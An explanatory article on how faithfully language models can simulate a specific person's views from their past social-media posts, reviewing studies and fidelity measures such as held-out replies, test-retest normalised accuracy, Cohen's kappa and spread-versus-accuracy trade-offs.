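# Simulating a specific person's views from their past posts: how faithful language models are and how fidelity is measured

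## What it means for a language model to answer as a particular person

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given enough of one person's writing followed by a question, it can produce an answer in that person's name, which may or may not resemble the answer the person would have given. The *target person* is the real individual whose answers the model has to reproduce. The *persona* is the model set up to answer for them, together with the information it has about them. That information is usually a *history* (the person's past posts or replies) or a *profile* (a written description, often drafted by a model from the history). Many studies call such a persona a digital twin and build it from surveys or interviews instead of posts. *Fidelity* is how closely the persona's answers match the target person's own, but the term means little unless a study specifies which aspect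 of the answers it compares.

Survey researchers want simulated respondents because real ones are slow and costly to recruit, and AI developers want simulated users to test their assistants on. Kang (2026) covers both uses in *User Simulation via Language Models*. A few writers want an AI built around one human. Gwern (2025), in *Guardian Angels*, proposes personal models that emulate a single user's personality and values, and the forum post *Alignment as uploading with more steps* argues that learning to imitate one human may be the way to give an advanced AI that human's goals.

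In a hypothetical case, a woman has posted on her town's forum for years. Many of her posts argue for building more homes, because rents are high and the council turns down too many applications. Many others defend the local woodland. Then the council approves a block of flats on one of the woods. Her posts give reasons to expect that she will welcome the decision or that she will fight it, and she has never written which matters more to her when housing and woodland conflict. A model answering as her would have to reply without that information, even if it had read every post.

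### What the model does with a prompt

The text a model receives is its prompt. As Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, explains for researchers without a technical background, the program first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of typically 50,000 to 200,000 entries. It then assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, given all the tokens so far:

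$$p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), the token "home" is likely after "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, but after "Can you eat", "bananas" is the more likely of the two. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. It usually picks with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, so the same persona can give two different answers to the same question.

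*Conditioning* means making the model's output depend on information about the person, either by putting that information in the prompt or by training the model further on it. If the prompt contains only a question about the flats, the model spreads its probability over the many replies people write about planning decisions. Adding the woman's posts before the question makes some of those replies more likely and others less likely.

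Kang gives a useful picture of why this works at all. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict text by an enormous number of different authors. Write $u$ for a reply, $c$ for the context and $z$ for who is writing and in what circumstances. The replies that humans give in that context then follow

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz$$

which is an average over possible writers, weighted by how well each fits the context. A pretrained model approximates this average, and adding the woman's posts to $c$ changes the weights. It moves them towards writers whose text resembles hers. She herself is nowhere in the formula (unless her posts happened to be in the training data), and a reply typical of people who write like her may still be one she would reject.

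Most models that the public uses have also gone through a second stage of training, which turns them into helpful assistants. Kang argues that this stage narrows the range of voices a model can produce, and that many reported failures of simulation come from asking an assistant to play a role. Kang compared pretrained and assistant versions across seven model families and five collections of conversations, and found that the pretrained versions wrote more like human users. The comparison concerned human users in general, so it doesn't show how much the choice of version matters when simulating one named person.

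### One person and a population

A *population-level persona* represents a group, or the average member of a population. The most common kind is the *demographic persona*, which gives the model only facts such as age, sex, education and region. Argyle and colleagues wrote a short first-person backstory for each participant in a large American election survey, with facts such as race, age, ideology and party. They then had GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, complete a sentence beginning "In 2016, I voted for". The model's average probability for Donald Trump was 0.432, compared with 0.477 in the survey.

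Argyle and colleagues wrote that a good match of this kind does not imply that the model can simulate a specific individual. For 2016, GPT-3's predicted vote agreed with the participant's reported vote in 87% of cases, but the backstory stated the participant's party, which nearly determines the vote. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans and 62% for independents. In the 2020 data, the figure for independents fell to 53%, barely better than chance. The woman is in the same position as the independents, because nothing she could tick on a demographic form would show what she thinks about building flats on a wood.

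*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) defines individual fidelity as predicting how far each person's answer departs from the average answer to that question. Suppose support for the flats averages 55 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the woman's answer is 20. A persona that returns 55 for everybody in town matches the town's average exactly but misses her answer by 35 points. In the four datasets in the paper, the models' predictions tracked the average answers but did not capture how individuals departed from them.

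### From survey groups to people's own posts

Researchers simulated groups before they simulated specific people. Argyle and colleagues called their simulated respondents "silicon samples", and market researchers soon adopted the idea to pretest questions and products. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies with mixed results. It also cites a test on the European Social Survey in which adding a country label to the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from -0.03 to 0.52, though the effect varied widely from question to question. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) used a newer model, GPT-5.4, and still found that its simulated samples diverged meaningfully from the human ones.

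Research turned to individuals in 2024, when Park, Zou and colleagues built personas of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews (*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*). Interviews are expensive and need the person's cooperation, whereas posts already exist. Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025) had GPT-4 write Reddit comments in place of real commenters (*How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*). Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in three languages (*Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*), and Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) collected 216,000 real responses by 26,000 people, including news comments, book reviews and replies to political blogs (*HumanLM*). Both 2026 studies used models with about eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), which is small by late-2026 standards.

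### Four things a persona might reproduce

Suppose the council runs an online consultation with two buttons, "support" and "object". The woman presses "object", then posts on the forum: "Happy to have the flats. Put them on the old bus depot. You can't replant a wood that age." A persona could match her in four respects, and matching her in one does little to guarantee that it matches her in the others.

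The **answer chosen** is the option picked from a fixed list. It is the easiest to score, since it either matches the person's own answer or doesn't. It also carries the least information, because people can choose the same option for different reasons. For example, a neighbour who dislikes one proposed building and a neighbour who wants nothing built anywhere would both choose "object".

Her **stance** is her position for or against a particular thing, as distinct from the emotional tone of her words. She supports the flats but opposes building them on the wood. *PsyMemBehav* (2026), a study of simulated social-media users, follows the common convention of sorting stances into pro, anti and neutral. With labels that coarse, she would be classed as pro if the researcher had worded the topic as "the flats" and anti if it was "flats on the wood".

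A persona can also differ from her in its **reasons**. If it replied "Object, the roads can't take the traffic", it would match her button and her stance on the site but give an argument she has never made. Among the things that shape a reply, Wu and colleagues distinguish beliefs, which are what a person thinks is true, from values, which are what the person cares about. They also distinguish values from stance, using the example of someone who values honesty but still tells a child that Santa Claus is real. The woman's values appear throughout her post history, but her stance on this site also depends on her belief that the bus depot is available. A persona without that belief could have her values exactly right and still take the wrong stance.

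The **wording** covers vocabulary, length, punctuation and tone. The same stance can be worded in many ways. Wu and colleagues point out that a person may disagree by writing "bad idea" one day and "not a good start" the next, and that of two people who oppose the same policy, one may be outraged and the other worried. A model can also match some parts of a person's wording and miss others. In one conversation from *IMPersona* (2025), which tested imitation of individuals in chat, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced its target's abbreviations and texting habits. The human chatting with it still identified it as an AI because its messages were far too enthusiastic for the target.

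Readers notice wording first, but it is a poor guide to the rest. Wu and colleagues complain that most simulators learn to copy surface habits, so that a model trained on the replies of someone fond of emojis picks up the emojis and misses the point of the reply. *PsyMemBehav* scores stance and style separately for the same reason. Which of the four matters depends on the use. A pollster may need to know only which button the person would press, but a council that wants to know whether moving the flats would satisfy its critics needs the reasons.

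### Hiding a real answer

In the basic test of fidelity, researchers hide a reply that the target person wrote, called the *held-out reply*. They give the persona the person's earlier history and the post the person was responding to, and have it generate a reply. They then compare the two replies. One comparison proves very little, so they repeat the test over many people and average the results.

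Cirulli and colleagues ran an early and simple version on two Reddit communities from the 2016 American presidential election, one supporting Trump and one supporting Hillary Clinton. They chose 387 users from the Trump community and 100 from the Clinton community who had been active in both 2015 and 2016. The 2015 comments served as history, and the more than 10,000 comments from 2016 served as targets. The prompt presented the task to GPT-4 as a role-playing game. It named the user, listed their earlier comments, gave the thread up to the missing comment and asked for the user's reply. The researchers also ran the same prompt without the history to see what GPT-4 would write from the thread alone.

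Without an author's history, the generated comments were mostly neutral about the candidate. With one, more of them supported the community's candidate, although the real comments they replaced were largely neutral. Opposition almost vanished, even though 11.0% of the histories in the Clinton community and 22.3% in the Trump community were hostile to the candidate. The history clearly changed the output, but for the dissenters it changed it in the wrong direction. GPT-4 also classified the comments, which is a weakness. Much of the comparison used overall shares of supportive, neutral and hostile comments, which can match even if every author is given someone else's opinion.

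Schwager and colleagues compared each simulated reply with the person's real one. For each of 650 test users per language, they hid the last reply in the record and gave the model between 3 and 29 earlier exchanges, a profile drafted from those exchanges, or both. A control condition supplied neither. They justify this method by noting that many earlier studies only checked whether simulated posts looked plausible. In one of their examples, someone had posted a complaint about a meeting that could have been an email, and the target person had answered that this was the story of their life. A model given the person's history and profile, and further trained on other users' replies, answered "You should be grateful you have a job." A rater asked only whether that reply looked human might well have accepted it, even though it is close to the opposite of what the person wrote.

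The test works only if the model has not seen the real reply. For the woman, the history must stop before the council's decision, and so must any profile drawn from it, since a profile that mentioned her objection to the flats would reveal the reply. Schwager and colleagues excluded the held-out reply from the text they used to draft each profile. Training data is harder to control. Models are trained on much of the public web, and Reddit threads from 2016 are old enough that GPT-4's training data may include some of them, in which case part of any match would be recall. Replies written after the model's training data ends avoid this problem.

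## What past posts reveal about a person's views, and what they leave out

A held-out reply is something the target person chose to post publicly. A persona that reproduces it matches the person's public behaviour, which is imperfect evidence of what they think.

A person's *held* view is what they think, their *privately stated* view is what they would say in a confidential survey, and their *publicly posted* view is what they write in front of friends, neighbours or strangers. Suppose the woman in the earlier example has reluctantly decided that the town needs the flats more than it needs the wood. She is a little ashamed of this, so in an anonymous survey she ticks "neither support nor oppose". On the forum, where many readers know her as a defender of the woodland, she writes that the council should have looked harder at the bus depot. A persona built from her posts could predict that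 message almost word for word and still tick "strongly oppose" in the survey. If it were built from a confidential interview instead, it could get the survey right but write a forum post she would never have published.

Researchers can't directly observe what a person believes, so they compare posts with confidential survey answers. These answers are probably closer to the person's actual views, but people sometimes misread questions, answer carelessly, or aren't fully truthful even with a stranger.

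In *Silence and Noise*, Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues (2026) surveyed 390 social media users and interviewed 20 about the gap between the views they hold and those they post on politics, social justice, health, the environment, technology and religion. Users were less likely to express their opinions if they had larger audiences, posted rarely or felt little support for their views. Those who did express opinions often shifted what they wrote towards what they saw as the group's norm. Wang and colleagues also describe *reinforcement*, in which someone posts a view at a different intensity from the one they hold, often a more extreme one. These findings are self-reported, and the associations don't establish that a large audience causes silence.

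If a person keeps quiet about a view, the model has no evidence of it and will guess. If they adjust what they say to suit their readers, their posts contain misleading evidence, and nothing in the text marks it as unreliable. Exaggeration does less harm, because the model still identifies which side the person is on but overstates how strongly they hold the view.

### Few topics, and a few people who post about them

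Most people's posts cover very little of what they have opinions about. For *Politics on Twitter* (2022), Bestvater, Shah and colleagues surveyed 2,548 American adults who used Twitter and collected a year of public tweets from those who agreed to share their account names. A third of the tweets were political, but people aged 50 and over, who made up 24% of users, wrote 78% of those. For the typical user under 50, only 7% of tweets were political, so 100 tweets from such a person would include about seven on politics across all issues.

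On Twitter, politics appeared in 44% of retweets and 26% of replies, but in only 8% of original tweets. Much of the political evidence there is therefore other people's words, which may indicate a person's stance but contain none of their own reasoning or wording. Persona builders often discard reposts. For *SYNTHIA*, Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025) had a model write life stories from Bluesky posts, excluding replies and reposts. This keeps the text in each user's own words, but if Bluesky users behave like Twitter users, it also removes most of the political content.

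Past posts contain even less about any single issue. Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, gathered 15,160 valid Twitter accounts from people who had taken a survey about the Covid pandemic between April 2020 and February 2021. Only about half had ever tweeted. Keyword searches found tweets about Donald Trump or the election from 3,323 of them and tweets about vaccines from 1,338. A model asked for these people's views on vaccines would therefore have had no post on the subject to read for more than nine in ten of them.

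Posts about politics come disproportionately from polarised people. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, used two waves of a large American election survey in which respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The wider the gap between someone's two ratings, the more often they posted about politics on Facebook and Twitter. Posting fell between 2020 and 2024 among people at every level of polarisation, but the relationship between the gap and posting grew steeper, particularly on Twitter. Pew Research Center (2019) found only modest differences in many attitudes between people who tweet often and people who rarely do. This is compatible with Törnberg's finding because Pew sorted people by how much they tweeted on any topic, not just politics.

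Törnberg's data also show how quickly an audience can change. When Twitter users are weighted by how often they posted, Democratic voters led by roughly 45 percentage points in 2020, but Republican voters had a small majority by 2024. Someone who posted throughout those years wrote for two quite different audiences. If they adjusted their posts to each, as many of Wang and colleagues' respondents report doing, a model could easily misclassify the adjustment as a change in their views.

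### Checking posts against the same person's survey answers

Joseph and colleagues ran the most direct test of how far posts and survey answers agree. They took 1,372 tweets by 1,129 survey respondents about Trump, lockdowns, face masks and Covid vaccines. Without knowing the survey answers, two annotators judged whether each tweet's author was for, against or neutral on the topic. The researchers then compared those judgements with the respondents' survey answers.

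Among people who weren't neutral in the survey, tweets that looked pro-Trump, anti-mask, anti-vaccine or anti-lockdown matched the person's survey answer over 90% of the time. But about 30% of people whose tweets looked favourable to masks or vaccines gave an opposing answer in the survey, and about 25% of those whose tweets looked anti-Trump said in the survey that they backed him.

These percentages depend on the sample, for which the researchers deliberately drew similar numbers of supporters, opponents and neutrals on each topic. In the survey, 66% of respondents favoured masks and 15% opposed them. With the survey's mix, pro-mask tweets would misrepresent their writers' views less often, because fewer of them would come from opponents. But the sampling doesn't explain why the tweet consistently looked more liberal than the survey answer when the two disagreed. Joseph and colleagues note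 that Twitter leaned left at the time, which may have affected what people were willing to write there. If so, a post is better evidence of its writer's views when it goes against the platform's prevailing opinion.

Annotators hardly ever identified a neutral respondent from a tweet with any confidence. This was partly because the survey coding counted someone "somewhat likely" to get vaccinated as neutral, and that person's tweet about booking an appointment would look like support. It was also partly because most of the survey answers about masks dated from May and June 2020, when the official advice was still changing, while most of the tweets came from July onwards, after masks had become a partisan issue. Joseph and colleagues conclude that people seem to tweet only once they have made up their minds. A persona built from such posts will tend to have firm opinions, even on questions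 where the person spent months undecided.

Some of the mismatch arose because people changed their minds. Most of the vaccine tweets were about getting vaccinated, and some came from people who had earlier said in the survey that they were very unlikely to do so. To test whether time could explain all of the mismatch, Joseph and colleagues compared each person's survey answers across waves. Two survey answers from the same person agreed much more often than a tweet and a survey answer did, whatever the interval between them, so time can't be the only cause. Other possible causes are social pressure, annotators misreading tweets, and tweets and survey questions being about different things. As an example of the last, many parents tweeted that homeschooling exhausted them but still supported the lockdown that had closed the schools.

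The annotators usually saw one tweet per person, while a persona normally draws on dozens of posts. More posts should help with ambiguous cases like the tired parents, but less with someone who consistently writes what their followers want to read.

An easier check is to compare a model's reading of an account with a human's. In *Artificially intelligent opinion polling*, Cerina and Duch (2026) had a language model extract demographic details and voting behaviour from the accounts of people posting about the 2020 presidential candidates. Its labels tended to agree with those of human raters. This is evidence that the model reads competently, but so did Joseph and colleagues' annotators, and agreement between readers of the same public posts can't reveal what the author left out.

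### Facebook posts and a personality questionnaire

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models a person's whole post history instead of a single post and asked them to fill in a personality questionnaire as that person. The models were much older than the study: GPT-4 and three small open models, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, with seven or eight billion parameters each.

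The posts came from MyPersonality, a Facebook app whose users took personality questionnaires and in many cases shared their data for research. Di Cursi and colleagues kept the 125 people with at least 25 posts. Their histories averaged 867 words, which is less than two printed pages. Each model had to adopt the author's perspective and respond to 60 statements on a five-point scale from "Disagree strongly" to "Agree strongly". Twelve statements measure each of the "Big Five" traits that psychologists commonly use: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Averaging the twelve answers gives a trait score between 1 and 5. If $\hat{t}_i$ is the score the model produced for person $i$ and $t_i$ is that person's real score, the error over $N$ people is

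$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|\hat{t}_i - t_i\right|$$

so an error of 0.5 means that the model missed by half a point on average.

Models could achieve a low error without using the posts, so the researchers added comparisons. They gave the same models the same questionnaire without any posts. They also drew scores at random from the distribution in an earlier survey of more than 130,000 internet users, and tried always guessing that survey's average or the midpoint of the scale.

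The main population comparison, a random draw, is easy to beat. Suppose that the real scores and the random draws follow the same normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected absolute error of a random draw is then $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 1.13\sigma$, while guessing the average for everyone gives $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80\sigma$. The random draw's error is about 41% larger, even though guessing the average uses no information about any individual. A model that beats the random draw may therefore only be giving average answers.

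The comparison with no posts is more informative. The models received the 60 statements either in one prompt or one at a time, and the format made a considerable difference.

| Trait | Model | Format | Error without posts | Error with posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | GPT-4 | One at a time | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Openness | Gemma | One at a time | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Agreeableness | GPT-4 | One at a time | 0.69 | 0.60 |
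| Agreeableness | Llama 3.1 | All at once | 1.33 | 0.68 |
| Extraversion | Mistral | All at once | 1.32 | 0.88 |
| Neuroticism | Gemma | All at once | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The random draw had an error of 0.68 for openness, 0.75 for agreeableness and 0.97 for neuroticism. Gemma beat the random draw on openness and neuroticism when given the posts, but did very slightly better without them. GPT-4 gained a little from the posts on openness and agreeableness. Llama and Mistral had large gains, but from very poor starting points. Llama's default answers on agreeableness were much worse than random draws, and any person's posts might have brought them closer to normal. Di Cursi and colleagues did not try giving the models a different person's posts, which would have settled the question.

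The models were also less accurate for some people than the averages suggest. The researchers split people by their score on each trait into the lowest quarter, the middle half and the top quarter. When GPT-4 answered one statement at a time, its errors on openness were about 1.1 for the lowest quarter, 0.4 for the middle and 0.2 for the top. The median openness of the 125 people was 4.25 out of 5, so a model that makes everyone sound fairly open will be right about most of them. For the least open quarter, GPT-4 with their posts did worse than the random draw.

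Models generally did best near the middle of a trait. They tended to give people at the extremes overly typical answers, or did well at one extreme and badly at the other. The clearest exception was GPT-4 on agreeableness, where the posts helped in more than one part of the range when all the statements were in one prompt. Llama and Mistral showed partial gains on conscientiousness. Simulating an average person doesn't require their history, so weak results at the extremes count heavily against these personas.

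Di Cursi and colleagues tested whether the difficulty lay in reading the posts or in answering the questionnaire by replacing the posts with the person's true trait scores. GPT-4 could then reproduce low, middle and high scorers on extraversion and neuroticism, but its results on the other traits were less uniform. Even with the true scores, the three small models mostly stayed close to the baselines at one end of the range or the other. GPT-4's main difficulty with extraversion and neuroticism therefore seems to have been inferring them from the posts. The small models had trouble both with inferring traits and with answering the questionnaire.

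More text did not reliably help. The researchers gave GPT-4 growing portions of the six longest histories, and its error fell for some people and traits, stayed flat for others, and occasionally rose. On the longest single history, GPT-4 was steadier than the small models, and Gemma stopped giving valid answers beyond about 3,500 words. Six people is a small sample, but Rahimzadeh and colleagues' results suggest why more text alone may not help. They split 250 of their model-written life stories into individual claims and checked each against the source posts. The posts supported 58% of the claims when the model had fewer than 20 posts, and 75% when it had more than 200. Extra posts made the life stories more faithful to the posts, but that doesn't help if the posts never touch on the trait in question.

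All of this concerns personality, and a persona that does badly on a personality questionnaire could still state its target's opinions correctly. The questionnaire measures traits such as how outgoing someone is, which a model has to infer from hints. The model doesn't have to infer the woman's position on building more homes, because she has posted it many times.

### Why a test on survey answers came out better

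Li and Conrad reached a more favourable conclusion in *Persona-Based Simulation of Human Opinion at Population Scale* (March 2026). Their method, SPIRIT, infers a profile from a person's public posts. The profile combines a structured list of attributes, such as personality traits and beliefs about the world, with a narrative about the person's values and experiences. A model then answers survey questions or responds to events as that person.

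Li and Conrad tested SPIRIT on the Ipsos KnowledgePanel, a nationally representative panel of American adults recruited by random sampling. SPIRIT's personas matched people's own survey answers more closely than demographic personas did, and the variation among their answers resembled the variation among real respondents' answers.

One likely reason for SPIRIT's better result is that it was compared with a description of the person's demographics, whereas Di Cursi and colleagues tested whether posts improved on the model's default answers and on population values. A persona can match a person's views better than a demographic description does and still match them poorly, so the ranking alone doesn't show how faithful the persona is.

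The questions also differed. Someone who has posted ten times about immigration has more or less answered a survey question about it already, and political opinions tend to correlate, so a model can often predict several from one. Facebook posts from the MyPersonality era, which averaged 867 words per person, may contain very little that distinguishes people with low openness from those with moderate openness.

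SPIRIT's written profile might also help by turning scattered remarks into something a model can use. In Di Cursi and colleagues' test with true trait scores, only GPT-4 made convincing use of an accurate profile, so support for this idea is limited.

The two results are compatible. On subjects people post about, a model can learn more from their posts than from their age, sex and education, even if the posts don't contain enough to place someone at the far end of a personality trait. A fairer comparison would ask the same people both kinds of question and use the same baselines.

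A randomly recruited panel represents the country, but a test that relies on public posts can include only the members who post and whose accounts are public. In Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter*, 1,026 respondents gave a valid account name, and 917 of those accounts were public. Many people on such panels don't use Twitter or never post on it. Good results for those who post are therefore weak evidence of how well anyone could simulate the rest.

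Li and Conrad propose keeping these personas as a virtual panel to study both stable attitudes and time-sensitive opinion. Time-sensitive opinion is harder to simulate because a profile written in spring contains no reaction to an event in autumn, so the model has to infer one from older attitudes. Updating the profile with new posts would add reactions only from people who had posted about the event. If people mostly post after making up their minds, as Joseph and colleagues suggest, the panel would probably show opinion settling sooner than it does. It would also be least reliable for the undecided people pollsters most want to hear from in the first days after an event.

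### Political leaning is easier than a particular view

Personas built from past posts do well when the target is broad enough, such as political leaning. *Agent-Based Modelling Meets Generative AI in Social Network Simulations* (Ferraro, Galli and colleagues, 2024) built personas of 100 real Twitter users from the 2020 American election, 73 of them Republican and 27 Democratic. A small open model with seven billion parameters inferred each user's personality and interests from their original tweets. In each of ten rounds on a simulated network, a persona could write a post, share someone else's or do nothing. A separate classifier, trained on the same 100 users, then scored the political leaning of what the personas produced.

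Between 86% and 89% of the personas kept the political leaning of the user they represented, across four runs with different ways of choosing which posts to show them. This is better than chance, but labelling everybody Republican would have scored 73%. The inferred interests also made the task easier, because they could include support for a named candidate. The model therefore often had the answer in its instructions, much as GPT-3 did when Argyle and colleagues' backstories named the voter's party. Most of the personas that changed leaning represented nonpartisan users.

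The match was weaker on a finer measure. The classifier scored each user and each persona on a scale of political leaning, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.5, where 1 would mean that the personas were in exactly the same order as the users. So the personas were usually on the same political side as their users, but only loosely matched how far to that side the users were. Neither number measures whether a persona agreed with its user about any single policy.

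The personas were also more repetitive than the people. Ferraro and colleagues measured how similar in meaning each author's posts were to one another, on a scale where identical posts score 1. The median was 0.27 for the real users and 0.53 for personas that saw posts matched to their interests. Showing the personas random posts instead brought the figure closer to that of the real users, so the narrowing came partly from the simulated feed. A similarly narrowed persona of the woman might repeat her side of the housing argument in post after post, and could easily miss the one occasion when she would have put the wood first.

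## How consistent people are with themselves, and why it limits any score

Some of a persona's errors arise because the person it simulates answers inconsistently. Suppose a woman tells a survey that she has "only some" confidence in her council, then answers "hardly any" to the same question two weeks later, although the council has done nothing new. Her opinion lies near the border between the two options, and she didn't think hard about it either time. Even a model that understood every post she had written could match only one of those answers with a single prediction.

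*Test-retest consistency* is how often people give the same answer when asked the same question again later. The gap should be long enough that people forget their first answers but short enough that few change their minds. Park and colleagues, who built personas of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews, chose two weeks. Their participants answered questions from the General Social Survey (a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances), filled in a personality questionnaire and played five economic games for real money. After the gap, they repeated these tasks but not the interview.

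People repeated 79.53% of their answers to the 150 survey questions in the main analysis. They repeated 88.4% of their answers to questions with two options, but only 72.3% on ordered scales. The rate was 86% for questions about background and work, 74% for questions about confidence in institutions, and below 60% for the personality statements.

The personas were generally more accurate where people were more consistent. Park and colleagues sorted survey questions into three groups by how stable people's underlying views on them are over two years. From the least to the most stable group, people repeated 74.6%, 77.4% and 81.7% of their answers, and the best personas matched 68.8%, 67.5% and 74.7%. The personas also did worst on people who hadn't finished high school and those with household incomes under $10,000, whose answers had changed most between the two rounds. Without the retest,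 a researcher might blame the model for all of the lower accuracy in these groups.

### Dividing by the retest

*Normalised accuracy* is an attempt to allow for this:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of the person's answers that the persona matches}}{\text{share of their own answers that the person repeats}}$$

A value of 1 means that the persona matches the person's answers as often as the person does two weeks later. In the 2024 result that made the study famous, personas built from interviews scored 0.85 and demographic personas scored about 0.70. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of people's personalities, warns that the 0.85 is a ratio, not a raw rate of agreement. The score also covers only recorded answers to questionnaires and set tasks, and matching those falls well short of passing for the person in conversation.

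A later version of the paper dropped 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated interview questions, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for at least a year while they were growing up. Its interview personas, still using GPT-4o, matched 65.67% of answers, for a normalised accuracy of 0.83 (65.67 / 79.53). The November 2026 version reruns everything with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model from Anthropic.

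| Information about the person | GPT-4o, normalised | Claude Opus 5.5, raw | Claude Opus 5.5, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 0.74 | 60.4% | 0.77 |
| Interview | 0.83 | 69.4% | 0.88 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.86 | 72.8% | 0.92 |

For the demographic personas with GPT-4o, the November version gives 0.71 instead of 0.74. With the newer model, adding the interview to the demographic description raises raw accuracy by nine points, and adding the person's other survey answers raises it by three more.

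Part of that last gain may come from the day on which people took the survey. The survey answers in the prompt and the answers the personas had to predict came from the first round, so a gloomy mood that day could have affected both sets. When Park and colleagues scored the same personas against the second round, the combined personas' lead over the interview personas fell from 3.3 points to 2.2.

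The November version puts raw accuracy next to the retest figure in its main text and moves the ratio to the supplement. A result in the supplement shows that the ratio can be badly misleading. On the personality questionnaire, the combined personas have a normalised score of 1.00, which should mean that they matched people as well as people match themselves. But their average error on the five-point scale was 0.47, compared with 0.30 for people's own answers between the two rounds. This is probably because the calculation averages each person's ratio, so anyone with a weak retest can pull the average up.

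### Why self-consistency is not a ceiling

It is natural to assume that nothing could predict a person better than they can repeat themselves, which would make 1 the highest possible normalised accuracy. This is wrong. Take someone who says yes to a question with probability 0.8 each time, independently of what they said before. They repeat their answer if they say yes twice or no twice, which has a probability of

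$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$$

A predictor that always says yes is right 80% of the time. Its normalised accuracy is 0.80 / 0.68 = 1.18.

The retest is really the score of one particular predictor, which copies the person's previous answer. If the previous answer happened to be the unusual "no", copying it is a poor strategy, and knowing what the person usually says works better. With two options and a probability $p$ of the usual answer, the ratio is

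$$\frac{p}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

which peaks at about 1.21 when $p$ is about 0.71. With five options it can reach 1.62.

Like the predictor that always says yes, personas vary little when asked the same question again. Park and colleagues ran the interview personas of 200 people twice with identical settings. The personas gave the same survey answer both times in 96% of cases, compared with 80% for the people themselves.

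How far the true ceiling lies above the retest score depends on which people are inconsistent on which questions, and two rounds of answers aren't enough to determine that. On questions with two options, the retest score was 88.4%. If people are perfectly steady on most of these questions and choose at random on the rest, the best possible predictor would also be right 88.4% of the time. If instead everyone wavers slightly on every question and gives their usual answer with probability 0.938, the retest score would be the same, since $0.938^2 + 0.062^2$ is about 0.884, but the ceiling would be 93.8%. The combined personas scored 83.8% on these questions, so they achieved between 89% and 95% of what was possible, provided that people's two answers were independent.

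A person's two answers may not be independent, because people remember what they said the first time. If the person in the first example recalls their earlier answer half the time and repeats it, their consistency rises from 0.68 to 0.84. The score of the predictor that always predicts yes then falls from 1.18 to 0.95, although neither the predictor nor the person's opinion has changed.

Hout and Hastings estimated the reliability of the survey's questions from panels of people who answered it three times, two years apart. Park and colleagues found that their participants' consistency over two weeks was higher than this estimate on 108 of the 131 questions the two studies share. They suggest memory or the online format as possible reasons and conclude that the retest is, if anything, a demanding benchmark. This answers the worry that an unusually inconsistent sample made the personas look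 more accurate than they were. The retest still isn't a ceiling, because even if people had no memory of their first answers, a good predictor could match those answers more often than they would repeat them.

The bottom of the scale is misleading too. Picking options at random matches 35.2% of the survey answers, which is already a normalised accuracy of 0.44. A measure called Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance,

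$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

so 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The correction makes a large difference for political attitudes and voting, the group of questions closest to what people argue about online. The interview personas with Claude Opus 5.5 matched 67% of these answers and people repeated 78%, which is a ratio of 0.86. But the personas' kappa was 0.28 and the people's was 0.56. After allowing for chance, the personas had only half of the agreement that people had with themselves. Adding survey answers raised their kappa to 0.41.

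### Being close and telling people apart

Counting exact matches makes sense when there are few options. For ratings and sliders, studies often give credit for near misses. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, score each answer by its distance from the person's own:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean absolute error}}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the persona answers 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

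Suppose half of a group answers 2 on a five-point scale and the other half answers 4. A persona that answers 3 for everyone is always off by one point out of a possible four, so it scores 0.75 even though its answers carry no information about any individual.

Two further measures show this. The *correlation across people* compares the personas' answers to one question with the real answers across the whole group. It is near 1 if the personas of people who gave high answers also gave high answers, and near 0 if there is no such relationship. The *ratio of spreads* divides the standard deviation of the personas' answers by that of the people's answers. A ratio below 1 means the personas' answers vary less than the people's.

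| Persona's answers | Accuracy | Correlation across people | Ratio of spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for everyone | 0.75 | Undefined, as the answers never vary | 0 |
| 2 or 4, by coin toss | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 for those who said 2, and 5 for those who said 4 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.9 for those who said 2, and 3.1 for those who said 4 | 0.775 | 1 | 0.1 |

The first three personas have the same accuracy, but only the third distinguishes the two halves of the group. A study needs to measure accuracy, spread and correlation, because the coin toss has a realistic spread, and the persona in the last row has a perfect correlation even though its answers hardly differ.

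The economic games provide a real example of the first row. Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' choices. By giving nearly everyone the same answer, it achieved an average error of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. That was lower than the error of any prompted persona (0.27 to 0.29) and close to people's own retest error of 0.21.

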